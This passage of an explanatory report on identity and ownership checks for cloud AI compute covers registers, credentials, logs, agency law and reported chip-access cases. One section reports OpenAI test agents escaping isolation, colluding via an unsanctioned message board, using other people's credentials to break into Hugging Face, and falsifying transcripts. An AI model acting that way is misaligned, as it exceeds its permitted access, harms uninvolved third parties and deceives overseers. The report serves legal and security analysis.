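The provider can use Singapore's company register to confirm that H holds 40% of Company A. To confirm that Ms P holds 60% of H, it needs records from the jurisdiction where H is incorporated. Not all jurisdictions publish shareholders' names, and Delaware does not collect them when a company forms. If H were a Delaware company, the public record would confirm that H exists but not that Ms P owns any of it.

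Stock exchange filings tend to be better for tracing owners, because listed companies must publish accounts and large shareholders must usually disclose their stakes, starting at 5% in Hong Kong. A chain of ownership is often easier to trace if it ends at a listed company, whatever country that company is in, than if it ends at a private family company.

Ownership registers record the natural persons at the end of the chain. They would be the most useful source, but many are closed to the public, and the company itself supplies the information.

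**Legal entity identifiers** are 20-character codes that identify companies in a free global database. Many entries also name a direct and an ultimate parent, so the database is useful for the ultimate-parent test. It uses the accounting definition of a parent, which is a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. It would probably show no parent for Company A, because a company with a 40% stake doesn't normally consolidate. It would not show Ms P, because the parent entries cover only organisations. Companies can also give a reason for not reporting a parent, and many let their entries lapse.

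Commercial databases combine registers, stock exchange filings and news reports from many countries, and can produce a chart of Company A's owners in seconds. They save a lot of work and sometimes show links that no single register contains. But if every database copied H's shareholders from the same outdated filing, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the filing alone.

Some ownership chains, such as the one through Company A's fund, don't lead to a useful answer. In a typical investment fund, a manager votes the shares while outside investors supply the money. Multiplying the stakes along the chain shows that an investor would need more than 83% of the fund to hold 25% of Company A, so the file may legally name only the manager and none of the people whose money is at stake.

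Nominees are harder to trace. A nominee holds shares in his own name under a private agreement to follow someone else's instructions. If Ms P had put her shares in H in a cousin's name, the chart, the register and the databases would all list the cousin. The provider could ask where he got the money to buy the shares, or why a man with no background in the business owns most of a holding company, but it could not get the answers from any public record.

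### Access to ownership registers at the end of 2026

The US federal ownership database was meant to cover more than 30 million companies. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report their owners, except those who are US persons.

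The change affects cloud providers mostly indirectly, because they never had access to the database. Congress meant it for government agencies, and for banks that had their customers' consent. But a provider that found a Delaware company in a customer's ownership chain could once assume that the government had, or would soon have, a record of the company's owners. Now the company's lawyers and bank may hold the only records.

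The **United Kingdom** has the most open system of the three. Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people with significant control over them, generally those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, and anyone can search the register for free. For years nobody checked the entries. Global Witness, a campaign group, analysed the register in 2018 and found about 4,000 supposed owners under the age of two.

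Since November 18, 2025, new directors and owners of British companies have had to verify their identities, and existing ones had to do so over the following year. This should remove invented people and make it riskier to use a stranger's name, but it won't show whether a verified person really owns the shares. If Ms P's cousin were the named owner of a British company, he could pass the check with his own passport, much as a willing front man like Mr T would pass the provider's.

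The European Union required member states to open their ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. Several countries closed their registers soon afterwards. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a "legitimate interest", and governments had until July 2026 to put those provisions into national law.

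Journalists and researchers who work on financial crime qualify for access to ownership registers. So does a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid a connection with money laundering. A cloud provider might apply on that ground, but its main concern is usually export control, so a register's operator could refuse the request if it applied the wording strictly.

The right place to look for Company A itself would be Singapore's central register, not any of these three. Singapore requires companies to identify their controllers, but only public authorities can search the register. The Malaysian data centre would have to ask Company A for the company's own copy of this information and trust that Company A had filled it in correctly.

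### An experiment on anonymous companies

Registers depend on somebody having identified the owner when the company was formed. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how often this happens by studying corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients and often supply an address and a director.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 service providers in 182 countries, and randomly varied the details. Some emails came from an ordinary customer in a low-risk country. In others, the customer's profile suggested corruption or terrorist financing, or the customer mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. International standards call for certified proof of the owner's identity, so the researchers recorded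 whether the provider asked for it in each reply.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Contrary to the common assumption, providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules made little difference, but when offered extra money, fewer demanded certified documents. Providers also reacted surprisingly little to obvious signs of corruption.

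These percentages cover only the replies, and many emails went unanswered. Some firms may have found the customer suspicious and deleted the message, while others may have been busy or had stopped trading. The experiment ended before any company was formed, so a firm that seemed careless in its first email might have asked for a passport later. The emails went out more than a decade ago, before Britain and the EU created their ownership registers.

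*Banking Bad?*, a later field experiment by the same researchers, extended the work to banks and again found that firms reacted only weakly to differences in risk. This supports the original result but isn't an independent replication. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2014 design at a similar scale since the registers opened, so the 2014 percentages are a poor guide to the market in 2026.

The experiment still shows a limit on tracing. If the service provider that supplied H never asked for Ms P's passport, the cloud provider can contact that firm, get its full cooperation, and learn nothing about who owns H. The cloud provider's best response is to refuse the order until H's owner comes forward, which is easier to do when the order is for 1,000 chips than when it is for a small web server.

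### RiCloud, Agencia and Aivres

Some owners do not hide their ownership. In November 2026, CBS News reported that two Chinese-owned companies in California had access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, examined corporate filings and ownership records for the investigation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Chinese-owned firms in US buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips*. The cases involve sales and leases of hardware, but cloud providers face the same task of finding out who owns the customer.

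The first company is RiCloud AI, a data centre business in San Jose. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that its parent is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, which is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was formed, and later gained "preferred" status, with early access to high-end chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

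RiCloud's ownership is much easier to trace than Company A's. Its parent is a listed company, and a search of public filings leads directly to Shenzhen. If RiCloud tried to rent a large cluster in Malaysia, the provider would almost certainly have to answer yes to the ultimate-parent test and to the question about any Chinese ownership. Those answers do not have the same effect inside the United States, because chips that stay in an American data centre have not been exported, as National Law Review notes. Nvidia reports its sales to RiCloud as American sales in its filings. It did not tell CBS what background checks it had made.

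CBS also examined a 2026 lease in which RiCloud agreed to provide 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company that had mainly imported whisky, for $120 million. Infobae's *Nvidia vendió chips de inteligencia artificial a dos empresas de California* (2026) gives Agencia's net profit for 2025 as $609,000. The contract was worth nearly 200 times that, which alone would lead a credit department to ask who was paying.

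Li Qiang chairs both Yuxing and Agencia. Agencia turned to data centres after his appointment and announced between $488 million and $598 million of commitments to AI infrastructure. His experience of data centres is a plausible explanation for the small company's change of business. But because he led the boards of both the customer and the supplier's parent, neither company's statements about the other are independent evidence.

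None of the five ownership tests would reveal that link, because a chairman does not have to own shares and the two companies do not have to own shares in each other. A provider would have to compare the directors of Agencia with those of RiCloud's parent. Even then, it would need a date of birth or another detail to be sure of a match, because the name is common and China's premier also has it.

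CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a Chinese military college, and that Li previously chaired Global Switch, a data centre company that Australia's defence department dropped as a supplier in 2024 on national-security grounds. A provider could reasonably ask more questions after learning this. But a degree and a former job are weak evidence of who directs a company today, and even weaker evidence of what RiCloud's customers run on its chips.

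Aivres, the other California company, is an "elite" Nvidia partner, the top tier. It was originally called Inspur Systems, after the Chinese server maker Inspur, and changed its name after the United States put Chinese companies in the Inspur group on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list. It has since shipped billions of dollars' worth of equipment to South-East Asia, some of it to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

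A provider that screened only the name "Aivres" would find no match, but the company's former names would lead it to Inspur. The current owners are harder to identify. According to Asia Times, an Inspur company's interim report of August 2023 described Aivres as a wholly owned unit. The same article quotes a commentator who said that Aivres was no longer a subsidiary. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2025 found that Inspur owned one-third of Aivres's parent company. The interim report and the Journal's finding may both be correct for their dates. Some later coverage of the CBS report still calls Inspur the parent.

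The 50% test doesn't apply to Aivres, and it wouldn't even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, because BIS limited the rule to foreign companies. A listed Chinese company could own all of a Californian subsidiary without bringing it under the rule. If the rule were in force and Aivres were a Singaporean company, the difference between owning all of Aivres and owning one-third of its parent would matter a great deal. The provider would then need a dated share register for the parent, and a provider that relied on the 2023 report could reach the wrong answer.

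## Who holds the credentials and what the company authorised

The five engineers and the contractor can start jobs on Company A's cluster, but the ownership checks don't cover them. Ms P, who owns almost a quarter of the company, can't start a job there.

AWS documents in detail how a customer gives people and software access to its account. Other large providers handle access in much the same way but use different names.

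### How access spreads inside an account

A new AWS account starts with one login, called the root user. AWS warns that anyone with its credentials has unrestricted access to everything in the account, including billing.

Because this login is so powerful, AWS recommends dividing it among several people. One group of administrators can keep the password while another keeps the second sign-in factor, such as a hardware key. The login's email address should forward to a group, and no single person should control both the mailbox and the telephone number that can reset the password. At a company that follows this advice, the account's most powerful login doesn't belong to any one person.

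AWS describes an account as a container for resources, and one account typically holds many users and roles. A large customer often has many accounts and groups them into an "organization". One account in the organization, called the management account, pays the bills for all the others. It can also create accounts, invite existing ones to join and limit what users in the other accounts may do, though those limits do not apply to its own users.

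AWS calls the management account the "ultimate owner" of the organisation. The term does not refer to beneficial ownership, since the people who run that account need not hold any shares.

Below the top-level login, Company A can hand out access in several forms:

| Form of access | Who or what can use it | What the AWS log records |
|---|---|---|
| Root login | Anyone with the password and a registered second factor | The root user |
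| Named user with a password or access key | The engineer, or anyone with a copy of the key | The user name |
| Role | Anyone whom Company A allows to take it on | The role and a session name |
| Role for software | A program on a rented server, or one of AWS's own services | The role or the service |
| Outside sign-in | Anyone whom Company A's staff directory vouches for | The directory's name for the user at sign-in, then usually only the role |
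| Delegated access | A supplier that Company A has let in | The role and the supplier's account number |

An access key is a pair of codes that a program uses in place of a password. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. AWS intends a role to be "assumable by anyone who needs it". Other providers call a login for software a service account.

With outside sign-in, the provider relies on a directory that someone else runs. If Company A's directory authenticates a user called "engineer3", AWS accepts the sign-in without knowing who engineer3 is.

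### Identity, sign-in and permission

Three separate checks come before a person can run a job. Identity proofing, which the provider carried out on Mr T, links an applicant to a real person. Authentication is the system's check, at each sign-in, that someone has presented the right password, key or device. Authorisation, in the computing sense, is the system's check that the login has permission for the requested action.

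At Company A, these checks apply to different people. The provider examined the passport of Mr T, who may never sign in, but has never seen the passports of the engineers who sign in every day. Company A presumably checked the engineers' passports when it hired them, and its personnel office keeps those records.

North Korean IT workers exploit this division by taking remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their employers issue them real credentials, so every sign-in succeeds and the logs look normal. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 122 days before anyone detected these workers, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. The 122-day median is longer than Company A's entire 90-day reservation.

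### What a log entry identifies

CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests to an account, records events such as starting a server or creating a login. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists what each entry can contain about the requester, including the type of identity, the credential and how the requester obtained it. The entry also gives the time and the network address, but none of these fields directly identifies a human being.

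Suppose the contractor signs in under his own user name, takes on a role called "cluster-admin" and starts 100 servers. The log entry for taking on the role includes his user name. The entries for his later requests identify only the role, which AWS describes as "Role identity only (no user)". An investigator can usually use the session details to match these entries to the earlier one, if both still exist. If the contractor took on the role from his own firm's AWS account, Company A's log would show the firm's account number and an internal code, and the investigator would need the firm's log to find his user name.

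Company A can reduce this problem by requiring everyone who takes on a role to supply a label, called a source identity. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the label stays fixed for the whole session, even if the user takes on a second role. But AWS leaves the choice of label to the customer, so all six administrators could enter "admin". The log also omits the label when an AWS service acts on a user's behalf.

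A log entry is better evidence of who signed in if the login used multi-factor authentication, because a thief would need more than a password. AWS now requires it for every root login, and the log can show whether a user signed in this way. Hardware security keys provide stronger evidence because the secret never leaves the device, so the log shows that someone had that particular key at sign-in. However, an engineer can still lend the key to a colleague. Software credentials usually have no second factor, because programs can't press a button on a key.

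To link a device to a person, an investigator needs to know who received the key, who was on holiday and who was in the building. Company A holds those records and also decides how long to store its detailed logs. An insider with enough access can shorten that period, as happened in a case prosecuted by the US Justice Department. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a technology company, used his administrator access to steal its data in December 2020, then tried to extort almost $2 million from it while posing as an outside hacker. He had reduced how long the company kept some of its logs. A break in his internet connection exposed his home network address, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

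CloudTrail records requests to AWS but not the work done inside the rented servers, which is its biggest gap for a training cluster. Engineers often start the servers once and then submit jobs through scheduling software that their own company runs. Company A's 1,000 chips would fill 125 eight-chip servers, so the provider's log might show one engineer starting 125 servers on the first day and very little for the next three months. Company B's staff could submit jobs throughout that time without any cloud credentials.

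### Three meanings of "authorised"

A log entry for a successful request shows that the system accepted it. People often call such use "authorised", which may mean that the company, the provider's terms or the law permitted it.

Training the weather model is probably authorised in all three senses. Company B's use of half the cluster is harder to judge. Company A's board may have approved it, but the provider's contract may forbid subletting without consent, and an export licence may be necessary because Company B has its headquarters in China. Company A's rules may forbid an engineer from running a personal project overnight, while the provider's terms do not address it.

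Whether that engineer also breaks the law depends on the country. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had been paid to search a licence-plate database. He used his own valid login, but for a purpose his department prohibited. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the main federal law against computer intrusion, because he was entitled to obtain the information in that database. English courts have been stricter with employees who look at records outside their assigned work, and Singapore modelled its statute on the British one. The same overnight job might therefore be an offence in Singapore but only a disciplinary matter in California.

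The provider is best placed to judge whether a customer has followed the provider's terms, since it wrote them and sees some of the use. But only Company A knows what it authorised, and it may have no written record. Standard cloud contracts give the provider little reason to ask. AWS's customer agreement, for example, generally makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it.

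### When one person's act binds the company

A company can act only through people, and agency law decides which of their acts count as the company's own. A person has **actual authority** when the company grants it, either expressly, as in a board resolution, or by implication, as part of a job. A person has **apparent authority** when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the person may act for it. Apparent authority can bind the company even if it privately forbade the act.

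Suppose Company A's contractor uses his administrator login to order another 500 chips. His contract covers only maintenance, so he has no actual authority to spend the company's money. But if he placed two earlier orders and Company A paid for both without complaint, the provider could argue that he had apparent authority for the third. The argument would be much weaker if the provider had relied only on an email in which he called himself head of purchasing, because people can't give themselves authority by claiming to have it.

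Singapore's courts applied this principle to the finance manager of Asia Pacific Breweries (Singapore). Between 1999 and 2003, he used forged board resolutions to borrow about S$117 million from foreign banks in the company's name, and he gambled much of it away. Two of the banks sued the company. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that the company was not liable for the loans, because it had never given the banks reason to think that he could borrow on its behalf. The banks had correctly identified the company and dealt with one of its real managers, but they still had no valid loan agreement with it.

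Apparent authority settles who bears a loss, so a court could hold Company A to the contractor's order even if nobody in charge had decided to rent the chips. A company can also adopt an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If Company A's directors learned of the order and chose to use the chips, that would probably count as ratification, but no log entry from the day of the order could show it.

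### Credentials that state a person's role

The banks in the Singapore case relied on paper documents that a manager could forge. A **verifiable legal entity identifier** (vLEI) is a digital credential meant to solve this problem. It builds on the 20-character company codes described earlier, and the same foundation oversees both.

An approved issuer first checks the company and its representatives, then gives the company a signed credential tied to its code. The company can then have credentials issued to individuals for official positions, such as chief executive, or for roles in a particular setting, such as maintaining a cluster as a contractor. Each holder has a private cryptographic key for signing documents. Whoever receives a document can check the chain of signatures back to the foundation and see whether anyone has revoked a credential in that chain.

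Company A could use these credentials to record how authority passes from one person to another. Mr T would sign the reservation contract as chief executive. The contractor's credential might allow him to start and stop servers until the reservation ends, but not to order more. If he tried to order another 500 chips, the provider's system could reject the order. If Company A dismissed him, it could revoke the credential the same day.

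This would be a real improvement on a scanned board resolution, but the provider and Company A would first have to agree on what each role permits, because a title such as "cluster administrator" doesn't specify what its holder may do. A thief who obtained the contractor's private key could still sign as him, and a front company could obtain valid credentials for its front man. Large cloud providers also don't appear to require vLEIs from customers, so Company A would probably still send the resolution as a PDF for now.

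### Stolen credentials

The share of cloud intrusions that involve credentials depends on what investigators count. Attackers got in through weak or missing credentials in 47.1% of incidents affecting Google Cloud customers in the first half of 2025, according to Chuvakin's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #12 Is Out!*. ISMS.online's *The path of least resistance* puts the figure for the second half at 27%. By then, flaws in other companies' software had become the most common way in for the first time since Google Cloud began publishing these reports in 2021.

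Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026) reports that Google found compromised identities in 83% of cloud and online-software intrusions in the same six months. This is compatible with the 27% figure, which covers only the first step into Google's own cloud. The 83% covers intrusions in which compromised identities played any part, which can include cases where an intruder entered through a software flaw and picked up credentials later.

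According to SecurityWeek, 23% of the cloud compromises Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with a deceptive phone call, 16% with stolen credentials and 15% with a deceptive email. These three routes, which total 54%, commonly end with an outsider using a real employee's login. Insiders accounted for another 14%, and software exploits for 6%.

Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, conducted more than 750 investigations covering both cloud and other systems. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that 65% of those intrusions began with identity-based techniques, a category that includes insider activity.

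These figures are shares of known incidents, so they don't give the chance that someone will break into a particular account. None of them covers large AI clusters separately. They still make it unsafe to assume that whoever uses a valid login is its owner.

In late 2025, AWS reported a campaign in which an intruder used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on servers in customers' accounts. The mining software was running within ten minutes of the first access. AWS's records about those customers, including their names, owners and means of payment, could all have been correct, but an investigator who assumed that the account holder was the user would have blamed the victim for the mining.

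A thief would find it harder to use Company A's cluster unnoticed for long. Its engineers expect to have all 1,000 chips and would soon ask why 200 were busy with someone else's job. A company with idle capacity, or with permission to rent more on credit, might not learn of the theft until it saw its bill.

### An employee's private use

An employee can misuse an organisation's computers without stealing credentials. In 2014, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The mining used more than $150,000 worth of computer time and produced coins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests.

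The case is old and the computers were not in a commercial cloud, but someone with access to a rented cluster has the same incentive. The mining was profitable only because the researcher paid none of its cost.

The universities could show that the work was unauthorised because they knew what they had approved. A cloud provider would have seen a valid user running jobs in a paid-up account. If an engineer at Company A used 20 of its 1,000 chips for a private project, that 2% of the cluster could easily pass for testing. Many AI companies also let researchers run side experiments, sometimes with only a manager's spoken approval, so even the company's own records may not show whether anyone agreed.

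### Software agents that exceed their instructions

Companies increasingly give credentials to AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they found ways to communicate and get online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for help with their test.

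Hugging Face's detailed evidence of the attack did not identify the company behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that staff reconstructed events from more than 17,000 log entries. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it.

Early in the attack, the agents gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Log entries for those credentials would have pointed to people who were not involved in the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Customer records at those services would have named the real account holders, who were not involved either.

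OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

The best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, working with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

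OpenAI published some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then received "GO" from a fellow agent and treated it as authorisation. Under agency law, that message could not confer authority, because authority has to come from the principal, here OpenAI. Some agents refused to take part.

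OpenAI authorised much of what led up to the attack. It chose the test, reduced the safeguards and gave the agents access to a service for installing software. But it describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the reasoning METR read is consistent with that.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI is what it knew beforehand. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. If a company knows what its software is doing and lets it continue, a court might infer some form of consent. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the warnings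 are better evidence of carelessness than of permission.

METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that it called "often-unreliable". It did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents during training. Like Sharp, the agents had also tampered with the evidence of what they did, falsifying parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale.

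OpenAI describes its test environments as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A correct KYC record for those computers would name OpenAI, its directors and its owners, and could correctly give the purpose as AI research and testing. The record would be very useful to an investigator who had traced the attack to those computers, because it would identify the company to contact. It would not show whether OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack Hugging Face. The evidence on that question was in OpenAI's instructions and the agents' transcripts, which a cloud provider would not normally see.

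OpenAI may be responsible even if it authorised none of this. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense, so a company could not escape liability just by arguing that its software had exceeded its authority. But the *Restatement* predates programs that choose their own methods over several days. Many criminal offences also require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose staff did not know what was happening.

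A signed credential for each agent could have stated what OpenAI allowed it to do, such as install packages and attack the test target. Investigators could then have compared each agent's actions with those written limits. The signed credentials would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, where they signed in with other people's credentials.

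## Resellers, intermediaries and split accounts

If Company B is the end user of half of Company A's cluster, the provider's file on Company A might not mention Company B. Gaps like this are common in the compute market, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons.

### How the account holder and the end user come apart

Resale is the simplest arrangement. A reseller rents capacity and resells it to others, either as its main business or, like Company A, because it reserved more than it can use. The tenants sign contracts with the reseller and get their logins from it.

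In a managed service, a specialist firm rents the chips, installs the software and runs jobs on the client's instructions, so all the logins belong to the specialist's engineers. The specialist may also train a whole model for the client and hand over the finished files, which fit on a few storage drives. The client can therefore get the main benefit of three months of computing without ever connecting to the cluster.

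Some operators build a cluster for one tenant. They buy the chips after the tenant has agreed to rent them, and the tenant takes nearly all the capacity for years. The operator owns the hardware but would not have bought it without that tenant.

Joint ventures complicate matters further because one company can be an owner, supplier and tenant of the same data centre. The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026) describes a venture whose lead investor is Ooredoo Group, a telecoms company. Ooredoo's Indonesian affiliate Indosat builds the business, Nvidia supplies the computing platform and Nokia supplies the network. The partners plan about 200 megawatts of capacity in the first half of 2027 and eventually a gigawatt, for customers across the region. A chip supplier could investigate every partner thoroughly without learning anything about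 those customers.

Large, well-known companies also rent computing capacity from others while renting out their own. Microsoft has committed $33 billion to smaller cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave*. One of them, Nebius, will provide about 100,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft's own teams, which leaves Microsoft free to rent its own data centres to others. Nebius's identity record for Microsoft would look the same if Microsoft rented out the Nebius chips instead.

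### Who holds which record

Each company in the chain normally keeps records on the next one along.

| Party | Records it normally holds | What those records normally leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Direct buyers, partner approvals, some warranty data | Who rents the chips |
| Server maker or distributor | Its own customer, serial numbers, delivery address | Later buyers and tenants |
| Company A's provider | The KYC record on Company A, the contract, bills and access logs | Company A's tenants |
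| Company A | Its contract with Company B, B's payments and any logins it gave B | Who receives the results from Company B |
| Company B | Its code, data, results and customers | Possibly even the name of the provider |

Suppose Company A's provider has correctly confirmed the company's registration, traced Ms P through H, checked Mr T's passport and authority, and obtained the names of all six administrators. The provider's file would be identical if Company A had never sublet any chips, so it is not evidence about Company B.

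From outside, the provider might notice that Company A has put half the servers on a separate network, or that somebody is moving large amounts of data to storage in China. But if Company B emails its instructions and Company A's engineers carry them out, the provider may see nothing unusual.

The provider therefore needs a contract that makes Company A disclose its tenants. A useful clause would require Company A to name any tenant above a certain size before that tenant gets access, and to give the tenant's registration number, headquarters, ultimate parent and number of chips. The provider could then look up Company B and contact it directly. The clause would also have to bind Company B, because it might pass 100 of its chips to somebody else.

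Company A could still lie, but the provider would then have grounds to end the contract. An investigator would also have a signed false statement, which is better evidence of concealment than a customer file with no answer because the provider never asked.

### INF Tech and Indosat

In some of the best-known cases of Chinese companies using foreign data centres, the provider reportedly knew who the user was before it bought the chips, although press accounts often present such use as concealment.

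In 2025, Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 servers for about $100 million from Aivres, the Californian server company discussed earlier. Each rack has 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Indosat made the purchase after Aivres had helped it secure a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Representatives of INF's founder, a professor at Fudan University, joined the negotiations, and INF signed the contract.

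By this account, INF was both the account holder and the intended end user. A competent check by Indosat would have produced an accurate record naming a Chinese company. Aivres also knew about INF. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. That process checks companies such as Indosat, but not necessarily their tenants.

The Journal's sources said INF would train models for finance and scientific research. INF said it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation. Export-control lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules at the time.

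PC Gamer also reports that the servers reached China. That is hard to reconcile with a sale to an Indonesian operator, or with the lawyers' opinion, because shipping those chips to China would have required a US licence. Remote use from Shanghai fits the other facts much better.

### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to specialise in marketing technology, also bought chips for a particular customer. In July 2025 it signed a $406 million contract with what it called one of the world's largest cloud providers and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips to install at a site in Osaka. The equipment arrived in August. A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a data centre in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300 chips would cost $521 million.

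The Financial Times, as relayed by ServerNews, identifies the customer as the Chinese technology company Tencent. Barron's does too, citing a person familiar with the matter. Datasection has not confirmed this. Its chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The identification therefore relies on unnamed sources.

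The Financial Times's sources said that another Tokyo company, NowNaw, acted as an intermediary to protect data. If NowNaw signed as the customer, a minimal file on the account holder would describe a Japanese company and not mention Tencent. If the reports are right, Datasection would still have known about Tencent, and some lenders apparently knew too. UDN's *騰訊遠端從日商取得Blackwell算力 技鋼和英業達是伺服器供應商* relays Barron's report that Datasection couldn't get finance from Japan's main banks because Tencent might raise regulatory and reputational concerns. Datasection instead sold warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, to a Singapore company that was already a major shareholder.

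Tencent's role was hidden from the public, but according to these accounts the provider knew about it. A lawyer who had advised the US government on sanctions policy told Barron's that the export rules did not restrict remote use unless the company posed a special security risk. Nvidia said that the rules, "by design", let approved firms run clouds outside controlled countries. Critics in Congress called the practice a loophole, which implies that they also considered it legal.

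Datasection also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. That could mean they approved Datasection as a buyer without considering Tencent as a tenant. The contracts reportedly let Datasection withdraw if US rules on China changed again, so the parties seem to have known the arrangement might not stay lawful.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Aivres supplied, is harder to classify. Its records identify a large Chinese-owned customer quite clearly, but they do not reliably show who ran Megaspeed itself.

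Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from business filings that its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. In November 2023, Tan Yong Pong, already a director of Swiftdata, joined Megaspeed's board, and Alice Huang (Chinese name Huang Le) left at the same time after eight months as managing director. Megaspeed also joined Nvidia's partner programme that month. Nvidia approved it within four days, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

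A search for Megaspeed in 2024 would have shown a local owner and a local director. But when US agents visited in June 2025, they interviewed Alice Huang as its chief executive. Singapore's government later said she had also been chairperson and one of the company's key controllers. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

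Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Figures for its purchases vary because they cover different things. Bloomberg found about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment in trade records. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, though an approved contract doesn't prove that the equipment was delivered.

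Some of the largest entries name Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* lists two of them, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. Tom's Hardware put the price of a full rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at about $3 million. If Apex's systems were similar racks, its deposit would have paid for the machines it was going to rent.

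The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for certain obligations. A tenant that finances its provider's equipment and has a claim on it has more influence over the provider than an ordinary tenant does, but this does not prove that Apex directed Megaspeed.

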